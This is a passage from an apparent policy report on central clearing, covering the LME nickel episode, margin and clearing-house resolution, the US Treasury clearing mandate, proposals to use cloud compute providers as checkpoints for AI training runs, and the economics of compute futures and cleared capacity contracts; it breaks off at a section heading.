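Nobody drew on the default fund. Traders who had sold nickel that morning lost their profits when the exchange cancelled the trades. The hedge fund group Elliott claimed $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million. The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, holding that the LME had the power to cancel the trades and had used it lawfully. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, fined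 the LME £9.2 million, its first fine on a British exchange. The regulator found that only junior staff had been on duty overnight, and that they had relaxed and then switched off the limits meant to slow extreme price moves.

The courts considered whether the LME had acted lawfully, not whether a clearing house should be able to protect itself in this way. A clearing house promises its users that winning trades will be paid, yet the exchange kept its clearing house solvent by cancelling some of them. That may well have been better than a string of defaults, but it moved losses onto firms that had broken no rule and had no reason to expect it. Those firms had no default fund or published order of losses from which to work out beforehand how much they might lose.

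### Making margin less jumpy

One remedy is to collect more margin in quiet times. Since 2013 EU rules have required clearing houses to do this in one of three ways. They can add a 25 per cent buffer and run it down in a crisis, give past crises at least a 25 per cent weight in the calculation, or set a floor based on ten years of volatility. With the buffer, the example swap would need $1.80 million of initial margin on an ordinary day. The 30-point move would trigger a call for $0.09 million more, instead of $0.45 million, but each side would have an extra $0.36 million tied up all year.

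A buffer does not reduce variation margin calls, as European energy companies found in 2022. Many had sold power in advance, and when prices soared they owed cash at once on contracts that would pay them back only months later. That September, Sweden offered 250 billion kronor of credit guarantees and Finland up to €10 billion of support, largely to prevent insolvencies among power companies that traded through Nasdaq Clearing. The companies were profitable but needed state support because margin was due before the contracts paid out.

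International reforms since then have mostly aimed to make margin calls less surprising. In December 2024 the FSB recommended that funds, insurers and other non-banks test themselves against sudden margin calls and hold enough liquid assets. In January 2025 the Basel Committee and its partner bodies published ten proposals on initial margin, including tools for users to estimate their margin under different scenarios. The EU's EMIR 3 reform made it easier for energy companies to use bank guarantees as collateral. Also in January 2025, the Bank of England opened a facility to lend to pension funds and insurers against British government bonds when the bond market is under severe strain.

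These measures set no general limit on how quickly margin can rise, and for good reason. A clearing house that holds margin down while prices are swinging may not have enough if a member fails the next day. But that caution burdens other firms, and Pirrong thought a clearing house had neither the incentive nor the information to take that burden into account.

### If the clearing house fails

A government can tell voluntary users of a clearing house that they chose the risk, but it is much harder to say this to a pension fund that the law required to clear. Users also cannot quickly move elsewhere, because a rival clearing house would need the same members, most of which already belong to several. *The Systemic Risk Paradox* (Chang) describes how a large clearing house reduces credit risk between its users, while its own collapse would threaten the whole system. Peirce (2016), in *Clearing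 the Way for Failure*, expected strong pressure for a government bailout if a clearing house were failing.

Squire thinks such a failure is unlikely. Banks commonly borrow for days and lend for years, so they can run out of cash while still solvent, but a clearing house takes on short-term debts only to the extent that its members supply matching short-term assets. This is a fair point about ordinary runs, but it applies less well to a day like the one in nickel, when several members were in danger of being unable to pay at the same time. Clearing houses have also failed before. In October 1987 the company that guaranteed trades on Hong Kong's futures exchange ran out of money, and the government helped to finance its rescue.

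Regulators now require two kinds of plan. Under a recovery plan, the clearing house saves itself through steps its members have agreed to in advance, such as collecting more money from them and reducing payouts on winning positions. Under a resolution plan, a public authority takes over. A 2021 EU law lets the authority write down the owners' shares, demand cash from members, cancel contracts, or transfer the business to another firm or a temporary public one. The law also requires the clearing house to put in a second layer of its own capital before it asks surviving members for more. Britain gave the Bank of England similar powers in 2023.

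American law is less clear. Credit Slips' *Clearinghouses in OLA?* (2017) questioned whether Dodd-Frank's procedure for winding up large financial firms could work for a clearing house. Most clearing houses cannot use the ordinary bankruptcy procedure for reorganising a company, because the bankruptcy code classes them as commodity brokers.

Resolution keeps the contracts running and puts a publicly accountable authority in charge, but it brings in little new money. Most of the cash would still come from the members when they could least spare it. In 2024 the FSB told authorities to ensure extra resources were available for resolution, and listed options including insurance and bonds whose holders would absorb losses. No authority has yet had to resolve a major clearing house, so it is uncertain how these powers would work in a crisis.

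### Treasury securities: a mandate that waited for capacity

The turmoil of March 2020 also led to the largest new clearing mandate since Dodd-Frank, the SEC's December 2023 rule on clearing US Treasury securities. The Treasury market had grown from about $5 trillion in mid-2008 to some $27 trillion, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Effects of Mandatory Central Clearing on the U.S. Treasury Market*, and the pandemic shock prompted proposals to strengthen it.

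The SEC's Treasury clearing rule requires each clearing house to make its direct members clear all their eligible trades, and to check that they do, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Provides a Path for Private Funds to Access Treasury Clearing* (2026). A hedge fund that is not a member has no duty to clear, but a member bank cannot make an eligible trade with it unless the trade is cleared. The SEC can therefore supervise a few clearing houses instead of thousands of traders.

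When the SEC adopted the rule, only the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) cleared Treasuries. The SEC now also lists CME Securities Clearing and ICE Clear Credit as clearing houses for them. CME won approval in December 2025, but *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* (Pielichata, 2025) reports that some of its members would not commit to starting in 2026.

Firms also needed contracts with clearing members, and legal opinions on whether foreign courts would respect a clearing house's rules. According to SEC remarks carried by Mondo Visione in 2026, firms outside the United States complained that they were unsure netting would hold up under their own law and that no clearing house operated around the clock. Who would pay for a default was also unsettled. Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* reported that the SEC needed more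 time to consider a new fund to protect against members' bankruptcies. Small brokers had objected that they would be paying for the largest members.

In an August statement, the SEC kept the postponed Treasury clearing deadlines of the end of 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repos, which are loans secured on Treasuries (Markets Media, *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing*, 2026). On 30 October it narrowed the requirement without delaying it again, exempting certain repos between companies in the same group and certain repos outside the United States (EconoTimes, *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos*, 2026). Gayed explains that a large bank's foreign offices may keep repos with foreign clients out of clearing up to a cap of 25 per cent from June 2027 (*The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, 2026). The cap falls each year until it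 reaches 10 per cent after June 2030.

The Treasury market had an experienced clearing house, a standard product and continuous prices before the SEC wrote its rule. Even so, three years was barely enough time to prepare for the first deadline, largely because the firms that had to use the system were not ready. Postponing the deadline let them catch up but also gave them reason to hope for another delay. The shrinking cap handles this problem better because it gives foreign offices more time while making it steadily harder for them to stay outside the system.

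## Proposals to use cloud companies as checkpoints for AI training, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed regulating AI developers through the compute providers that rent them chips, much as the SEC's Treasury rule regulates hedge funds through clearing houses. A provider would identify each large customer, measure what it ran and, in the stronger versions, withhold chips until a regulator had approved the training run. This is safety clearance, with the provider enforcing the regulator's decision. Nobody has proposed making the provider pay for harm the model later causes.

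### Why regulators looked at computing capacity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made an early case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because people can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. The owner of the chips can count how much work the chips do and lock a user out. Only a few companies design the chips, manufacture them and build the machines that make them, so governments have few firms to deal with.

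Sastry and colleagues listed twelve possible controls on computing power, from compulsory reports on training compute to "multiparty control", under which a risky run could start only with the consent of more than one party. The 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of the twelve, if any, were desirable. They expected such controls to weaken as algorithms and chips improved, and to miss small specialised models with dangerous abilities. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to use the controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

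The physical argument still holds, but developers now use compute differently. In early 2024 most of it went into one long initial run, called pre-training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and into letting finished models reason at length before they answer. The size of the pre-training run is therefore a poorer guide to what a model can do. American export controls dealt mainly with where chips were shipped in 2024, but by late 2026 they also covered who could use them remotely.

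### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. It modeled this on banks, which have to identify customers and act against illicit payments, and airlines, which have to check passengers and sometimes refuse to let them board.

As securers, providers would protect AI models from theft. They already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop most opportunists, but Heim and colleagues thought these defences were almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Developers would also have to protect the parts of the system they run themselves.

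Keeping records would take little extra work, because providers already log who uses their machines and for how long. If a model caused harm, investigators could use the logs to find out who trained it. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to disclose most of this information only when a law or a warrant required it, though they accepted that regulators might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

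A cloud provider acting as a verifier has to actively check developers' claims. For example, a developer might say that it is training several small models, which the law does not regulate, rather than one large model, which it would have to report. The provider would compare this claim with how the chips were being used and refer any mismatch to the regulator.

As an enforcer, the provider would refuse to supply compute above a set amount until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. It could also pause a run that exceeded its approval. Providers can already cut off a customer's account, but cutting off a particular model is harder because they do not normally know which models a customer is running.

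### What billing and technical data can reveal

Heim and colleagues' main technical claim is that providers can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. They base it on public documents and on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
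| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Training or inference, and how much compute | Partly, with a loss of performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Partly, with a loss of performance |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learned from | Providers do not normally see these |

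Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. To estimate how much compute a customer used, a provider can multiply

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

The Nvidia H100, a leading chip when the paper came out, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If 38,000 of them run for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed, the total is

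38,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues say such a run would need around 60,000 H100s, which looks too high given the chip's rated speed. The provider knows from its invoices how many chips were used and for how many hours, but it has to assume what share of peak speed they reached or measure it on the machines.

The result is the most compute that any single training run could have used. A customer could have used the same 10²⁶ operations to train one large model or twenty small ones, or to serve a finished model to the public. To tell these uses apart, the provider would look at chip activity and network traffic. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. The provider would ask the customer to declare what it was doing,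 then would run an automatic check and look more closely at doubtful cases.

In one set of experiments they cite, software trained on more than 3,000 recorded workloads could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that this result may not hold in commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large workloads a year, of which 10 are reportable, and its software misclassifies about 5 per cent of the reportable workloads and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable workloads and about 50 of the others, so more than four in five alerts would be false.

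Reinforcement learning has probably made the task harder. A model that learns from its own attempts spends much of its training generating output, which looks like inference. One that practises with online tools may also be in regular contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues expected the patterns to change and said providers would need to keep updating their methods.

A developer might also split a run across several providers so that none of them saw all of it. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for the largest runs, since few companies have enough capacity and splitting the work slows it down. That argument is weaker for runs only slightly above a threshold, and better algorithms allow runs of that size to produce more capable models over time. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to compare information while protecting customers' secrets, but noted that competition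 law might restrict this.

A provider that cannot see code or data cannot tell whether a developer trained a model on biological sequences or tested it for safety. Confidential computing might solve this. It uses a sealed area inside a chip to prove one fact about a program without revealing the rest, so a developer could prove that it had run a particular test on a model and what the result was. In 2024 these techniques had not yet been validated in commercial use.

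Even with better measurement tools, checks by compute providers would not be fully equivalent to financial clearing. A provider can measure a training run without knowing its purpose, as LCH can with a swap, but a count of operations is not an estimate of harm. At best, the count helps a regulator decide which runs to examine.

Heim and colleagues called their proposal a conceptual model, left its international legal problems to later work and expected it to help only with risks from large-scale AI. They thought that new techniques might one day make large data centres less necessary, that compliance costs could keep small firms out of the market, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

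### Thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned some of these ideas into American policy. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The 38,000 chips in the example would fall below that threshold, even though they could train a reportable model in three months.

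The order gave cloud companies a role only where the customer was foreign. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer's identity, find out who ultimately owned the customer and report large training runs. Critics said that identifying all foreign customers would do little against hackers, invade privacy and drive business to foreign competitors. Heim and colleagues wanted to limit the identification requirement to customers using frontier amounts of compute, but to include American customers, whose reports nobody was checking. They also noted that providers had no explicit duty to stop a foreign customer from training a model that it might later misuse.

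President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the customer rule. California used the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to define the models covered by its 2025 law on frontier developers. Its count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the problem of compute used after the initial run.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and assess and reduce the risks, although it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's power to enforce them to start in August 2026. The Act does not require the cloud company to check the developer's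 figures.

### Export controls reach the cloud

The United States has gone furthest in regulating access to compute through its export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. For years these controls did not cover cloud services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy.

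In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some trained models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies risked helping a customer break the law under the rule, so they were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

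Checks on remote users returned a year later, as a condition for selling certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. The bureau also wants a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms what the chips can do, which is much easier to certify than how a customer will use them.

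A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. They must also perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners, according to the text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

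The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. They would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed, one fiftieth of the threshold in Biden's order. The rule treats data centres that work as a single network as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among connected buildings.

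This rule has many of the features that Heim and colleagues wanted, including ownership checks, a compute threshold and a licence required before service begins. But its restrictions depend on where a customer's parent company is based, not on whether the customer's model is safe. It does not limit how many chips an American developer can rent, or for what purpose. The details may change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

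Congress had been working on the same gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips directly under export law. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed legal clarity before they reported customers. Neither bill would require providers to check whether a training run was safe.

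### Tradable permits

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposed instead that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and sell permits to use it. A riskier run would need more permits, as a riskier loan requires more capital under banking rules, and independent evaluators would inform the risk weight. Developers could trade permits with one another. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating, and income from the scheme could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

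As a hypothetical example, suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $500,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100 permits before weighting. If good safeguards give the run a weight of 0.8, it needs 80 permits, which cost $40 million. If weak safeguards give it a weight of 1.5, it needs 150 permits, which cost $75 million. The developer would therefore save money by improving its safeguards if the improvements cost less than $35 million.

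Christoph admits that "compute is not harm", and that a regulator would struggle to define a high-stakes run and to stop developers from splitting one into smaller pieces. Monitoring could also become a means of government surveillance. Christoph replies that the EU's carbon market also began badly, with too many permits and a price crash, but that emissions under it have since fallen by about 47 per cent.

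The comparison with carbon is weakest on permit trading. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so regulators can let companies decide among themselves where to cut. The danger from AI may come from a single model, and a cap on total compute would not stop a rich developer from buying enough permits to train it. The scheme would work better as a charge that rewards precautions than as a safety clearance. For the most dangerous training runs, the regulator would still need the power to refuse a permit at any price.

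### Providers that own, fund or compete with developers

A checkpoint is useful only if the company running it is willing to stop a customer. A provider renting out the 38,000 H100s from the earlier example for 90 days at $2 an hour each would earn about $164 million, which it would lose by refusing the run. A clearing house earns fees too, but it and its members lose money if it accepts a bad risk. A compute provider has no comparable stake in the safety of its customers' models unless the law creates one.

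Many cloud providers also invest in AI developers or compete with them. Heim and colleagues pointed to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, both of which the US Federal Trade Commission began to examine in January 2024. An investor gains when the developer's models improve quickly, and Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships. Google has rented computing power to Anthropic while training rival models, so a duty to inspect Anthropic's runs would let it see a competitor's plans. A provider might report too little about a firm it had invested in, or be too quick to delay a rival's training.

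Heim and colleagues suggested regulating the providers themselves, with licences, spot checks, whistleblower protection and rules to keep them independent enough of their customers. Competition authorities could also limit the closest partnerships between providers and customers. These measures would help, but each requires a regulator that can tell when a provider is reporting falsely, and having to watch providers more closely reduces the work the regulator saves by using them.

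Some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, so there is no customer to check. A law requiring cloud companies to check their customers would miss those training runs and give other developers a reason to build their own data centres. Heim and colleagues therefore define a compute provider broadly enough to include a firm that supplies only itself. This closes the legal gap, but such a firm would be checking its own training runs.

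The clearing exemption for swaps within a corporate group is not a useful precedent for AI, because the people at risk from an AI model are outside the company. A rule that covered firms like Google and Meta would have to apply to the training run or the data centre instead of the rental contract, as Biden's order did with its reporting thresholds. A government official, or one of the independent auditors that developers began to admit in 2026, would then have to inspect the run.

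## Computing capacity as a traded contract, 2025 and 2026

In a compute contract, the developer promises to pay and the provider promises to deliver capacity, and either can default. In principle a clearing house could stand between them, as it does between two banks, and guarantee the provider its rent and the developer its capacity. This would be financial clearing in the literal sense. No clearing house appears to do this yet, but by late 2026 several exchanges wanted to trade futures on the price of renting AI chips. The main obstacle was doubt about whether that price was reliable.

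### What developers have promised to pay

OpenAI has signed some of the largest contracts. In March 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that OpenAI would pay it up to $11.9 billion, and by September the two had raised the total to about $22.4 billion. Also in September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That would average about $60 billion a year, and OpenAI was losing money when it signed. In November 2025 Amazon announced a seven-year contract with OpenAI worth $38 billion.

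A provider must buy chips and build data centres before it receives most of the rent, and it often borrows to do so. If the developer stops paying, the provider still has its debts and must find another customer for machines that lose value every year. If the provider fails, the developer may lose its capacity in the middle of a training run. Paying part of the rent in advance protects the provider, much as initial margin protects a clearing house, but the developer may lose that money too if the provider goes bankrupt.

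The headline amounts overstate what a default would cost, because the provider can rent the chips to somebody else. Its loss is the difference between the old rent and the new one, plus any rent lost while the chips sit idle. That loss could still be large, and outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear it. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In one example of circular financing, Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI. A default by OpenAI could therefore hurt Nvidia both as a shareholder and as a supplier.

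### Futures on the price of renting a chip

A futures contract is an exchange-traded contract that fixes a price today for something at a later date. On 11 August 2026 CME Group (2026) announced two futures on the rent of Nvidia chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), one for the H100 and one for the newer B200. The start-up Silicon Data compiles the two indexes of hourly rents that determine the payments.

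The terms are in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for an average month, and CME planned a separate contract for each of the next 36 months. The buyer never receives any computing time, because the two sides settle in cash. Suppose a company buys one H100 contract at $2.00 an hour and the index ends at $2.30. The company gains

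730 × $0.30 = $219,

which offsets the extra rent on one chip for that month. The 90-day run on 38,000 H100s from the previous section uses about 82 million chip-hours, so a developer would need some 112,000 contracts to hedge it. Each 10-cent rise in the index would then pay the developer about $8.2 million.

CME's clearing house would guarantee these futures, since American exchanges must arrange clearing for everything they list. Part of the price risk in compute would therefore pass through a central counterparty without any new mandate. The rental contracts would not be cleared, so a developer that had hedged its rent would still lose its capacity if the provider failed, and the provider would still lose its customer if the developer failed.

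The hedge would also be inexact. Silicon Data's indexes track on-demand rents, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, but companies negotiate multi-year contracts in private. And a developer signing a five-year contract could hedge only the first three years at the start.

CME has several competitors. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) said on 19 May 2026 that it would launch GPU futures with the data company Ornn, and Architect announced on 28 May that it would open an American exchange for compute, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Finance Magnates reports that ICE also plans a contract on an index that adjusts computing capacity and connectivity for energy use. Architect intends to cover chips from more than one manufacturer. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's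 chief executive, Terry Duffy, said the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar and asked why CME's contracts needed a long review.

CME had planned to start trading AI computing futures on 5 October. In September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because of "novel or complex issues". The Chinese news site 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times and The Information, reports that on 4 November CME agreed to extend the review by a further 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading cannot now begin before early 2027.

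CME's condition makes commercial sense because traders, as with swaps, prefer the busiest market, so an exchange that starts two months late may never catch up. The condition also means that one exchange's delay can hold up all the others.

### What the CFTC doubted

The CFTC issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) on 19 August, eight days after CME's announcement. The agency was friendly to the idea. According to Markets Media, its chairman, Michael Selig, argued that America could not win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for compute, and called the request a first step towards clear rules. The CFTC also cited an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

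But the CFTC's preliminary view was that compute may still lack three qualities that commodities behind derivatives usually have. The first is fungibility, meaning that one unit is as good as another. A barrel of a given grade of oil will do for any buyer of that grade, but an hour on an H100 is worth more if the chip sits in a cluster with thousands of others and a fast network between them. The second is standardisation, which the CFTC doubted because prices vary "dramatically" with the provider, the region and the form of contract. The third is a clear definition, since people had not agreed what the commodity was. It might be an hour on a particular chip, or a quantity of inference tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

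Compute also lacked liquidity. The CFTC understood that most of the economic value in compute is in private agreements between two companies, which seldom disclose them. It asked whether it should permit a contract that settles against a price calculated from data the agency might be unable to observe or verify.

Compute may therefore fail the tests that regulators applied to swaps before they made clearing compulsory. The CFTC raised its doubts at an earlier stage, when it was only deciding whether to allow voluntary trading in the contracts.

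American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC was worried that dominant firms might control the price. It described how a provider could move an index by changing its advertised rate, shifting capacity towards or away from a platform whose trades count towards the index, or refusing to rent while the index maker is collecting prices.

A made-up example shows why this might pay. Suppose a provider has sold 50,000 futures contracts, which cover 36.5 million chip-hours, and the settlement price is the average rent on only 1 million chip-hours. If the provider rents out enough chips cheaply to lower the average by 10 cents, it gives up $100,000 in rent and gains $3.65 million on its futures. It profits because its futures cover 36.5 times as many chip-hours as the rentals that set the price. A limit on how many contracts one firm may hold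 would reduce this profit, and the CFTC asked how to set such limits. It also asked whether an exchange should have to share information with every provider and platform whose prices enter the index.

Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, counts more than 100 responses. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that without an American market, prices would form on scattered platforms or abroad. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, expected manipulation of any index built on short-term rentals, because it takes so little money to shift those prices. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, thought the futures were useful in principle but shared the concern about the index. He said that related companies in a thin market can trade with one another to make demand look stronger than it is.

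Some of these people had money at stake. DRW, a trading firm that supported the futures, backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts. Compute Desk has an arrangement with CME's rival Architect. Bahou's argument is still strong because it depends on the size of the rental market, which the CFTC can check.

The Hyperliquid Policy Center, a group linked to a cryptocurrency trading platform, described two sets of companies that might use the contracts: data centre operators and their lenders, which lose when rents fall, and developers and companies that run models for others, which lose when the price of tokens rises. The group conceded that no contract would match a particular company's costs exactly, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It wanted the CFTC to accept more than one index, with limits on positions and borrowing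 and full disclosure of methods. Ornn, which has its own plan with ICE, argued that existing law was enough if the CFTC applied it according to broad principles (Lai, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, 2026).

Nobody can store an unused chip-hour and sell it later, which makes compute harder to trade, and better data cannot change that. Compute contracts could still work, since electricity is also hard to store and the CFTC named it as a precedent from which regulators could learn. But electricity from different power stations is interchangeable once it reaches the grid, and no comparable grid connects the world's data centres.

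### Novating a five-year capacity contract

Futures cover only price risk. To protect developers and providers from each other's failure, a clearing house would have to take over the rental contract itself. The existing American mandate would probably not require this, because its definition of a swap excludes sales of a physical commodity for later delivery when the parties intend to deliver. A developer that rents chips to use them looks much like the buyer in such a sale.

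Suppose a developer agrees to rent 10,000 H100s from a provider for five years at $2 an hour per chip. One year's use is 87.6 million chip-hours, so the whole contract costs $876 million. All the prices here are assumptions, and the example ignores interest. A clearing house accepts the contract and novates it. The developer now owes its rent to the clearing house, which owes the same rent to the provider. The provider owes 10,000 working chips to the clearing house, which owes them to the developer.

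If the developer fails after one year, the clearing house must keep paying the provider $2 an hour for another 350.4 million chip-hours, a total of about $701 million. It can recover some of this by renting the chips to someone else. If four-year capacity now costs only $1.20 an hour, it loses

350.4 million × ($2.00 − $1.20) ≈ $280 million.

If the provider fails, the clearing house has to find 10,000 equivalent chips for the developer. It loses money if they now cost more than $2.

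| Market price for the remaining four years | Loss if the developer fails | Loss if the provider fails |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $280m | none |
| $1.80 | $70m | none |
| $2.50 | none | $175m |

The middle row could arise even if rents fell just as both sides expected. Rents for a given chip tend to fall as better ones appear. If both sides expected hourly rents of $2.80, $2.40, $2.00, $1.60 and $1.20 over the five years, a fair flat price would be the average, $2. But the developer would pay less than the market rate in the first year and make up for it later. After one year the remaining capacity would be worth an average of $1.80 an hour, and the developer would owe $70 million more than it was worth. A provider with a fixed-price contract is therefore lending to its customer in the early years, often without calling it a loan.

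Variation margin would deal with this if the clearing house knew the daily price of four-year capacity. An index of on-demand rents does not give that price, and developers and providers could argue over it, as AIG and its counterparties did over the price of mortgage securities.

Initial margin would depend on how long the clearing house needed to find a new tenant. Assume that the price of the remaining capacity has a daily standard deviation of 2 cents. Each cent is worth $3.5 million, so the simple margin formula used earlier for swaps gives about $36 million for a five-day close-out. Placing 10,000 chips with a new customer could easily take 60 trading days, which raises the margin to

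2.326 × 2 × √60 × $3.5 million ≈ $126 million.

This is 18 per cent of the remaining rent, and each side would have to post it. Even that may be too low, because developers are most likely to fail when demand for AI falls short of expectations, and weak demand would also push down rents. The clearing house would then be offering thousands of chips to a market with few buyers. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the loss from a default grows as the default becomes more likely. The new American export rule would further reduce the number of possible tenants.

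The failure of the provider raises a different problem, because a developer in the middle of a training run needs replacement chips soon and in one place, while a bank that loses a swap needs only money to replace it. If no other provider has 10,000 chips to spare, the clearing house can pay compensation but cannot deliver the capacity it promised. The best replacement may be the same machines under a new owner, but the provider's lenders may have a claim on them, and a bankruptcy court may decide who gets to use them. The American legal protections that let a clearing house close out a failed member's swaps at once were written for financial contracts and might not cover a lease of computing capacity.

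Daily margin could also cause the defaults it is supposed to contain. If rents fell 40 per cent soon after a developer signed a $38 billion contract, the developer would owe about $15 billion in variation margin, years before most of the rent came due. If rents rose instead, the provider would have to pay margin in cash, although the higher rents would make its other capacity more valuable. European power companies faced the same problem in 2022.

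Under a simpler arrangement, the clearing house would clear only a swap on the rental price and leave delivery to the developer and the provider. It would then never have to find chips. But as with CME's futures, the developer would have no protection if the provider stopped delivering.

### Why netting would save little

Netting lowers margin for a bank that buys from one dealer and sells to another, because the two positions offset each other. Few firms both buy and sell computing capacity. Providers mostly sell it and developers mostly buy it, so when a developer clears two contracts, they usually add up to a larger position instead of offsetting.

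A clearing house would cancel some debts. Suppose the developer has a second contract of the same size and remaining length, with another provider, at $1.50 an hour. If the market price is $1.75, the developer is $87.6 million worse off than at the market price on the first contract and $87.6 million better off on the second, and the clearing house nets the two sums to zero. But each 10-cent fall in the market price costs the developer $35 million on each contract, or $70 million in all. The clearing house has to set initial margin for that combined risk, so netting doesn't reduce the developer's initial margin.

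The best candidates for netting are companies that both rent and supply capacity. Microsoft, for example, has rented chips from CoreWeave while selling computing capacity to OpenAI. The two contracts offset each other only if they cover similar chips over similar periods.

The warning from Kubitza and colleagues about one-sided traders is a better guide to this market than Duffie and Zhu's netting formula, since almost every member of a compute clearing house would be such a trader. The formula does not fit because a fall in rents changes the value of all of a developer's contracts in the same direction. The clearing house would also have few members, so if one big developer failed, its direct competitors could be left to pay for the loss and bid for its chips.

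### What the clearing house would see

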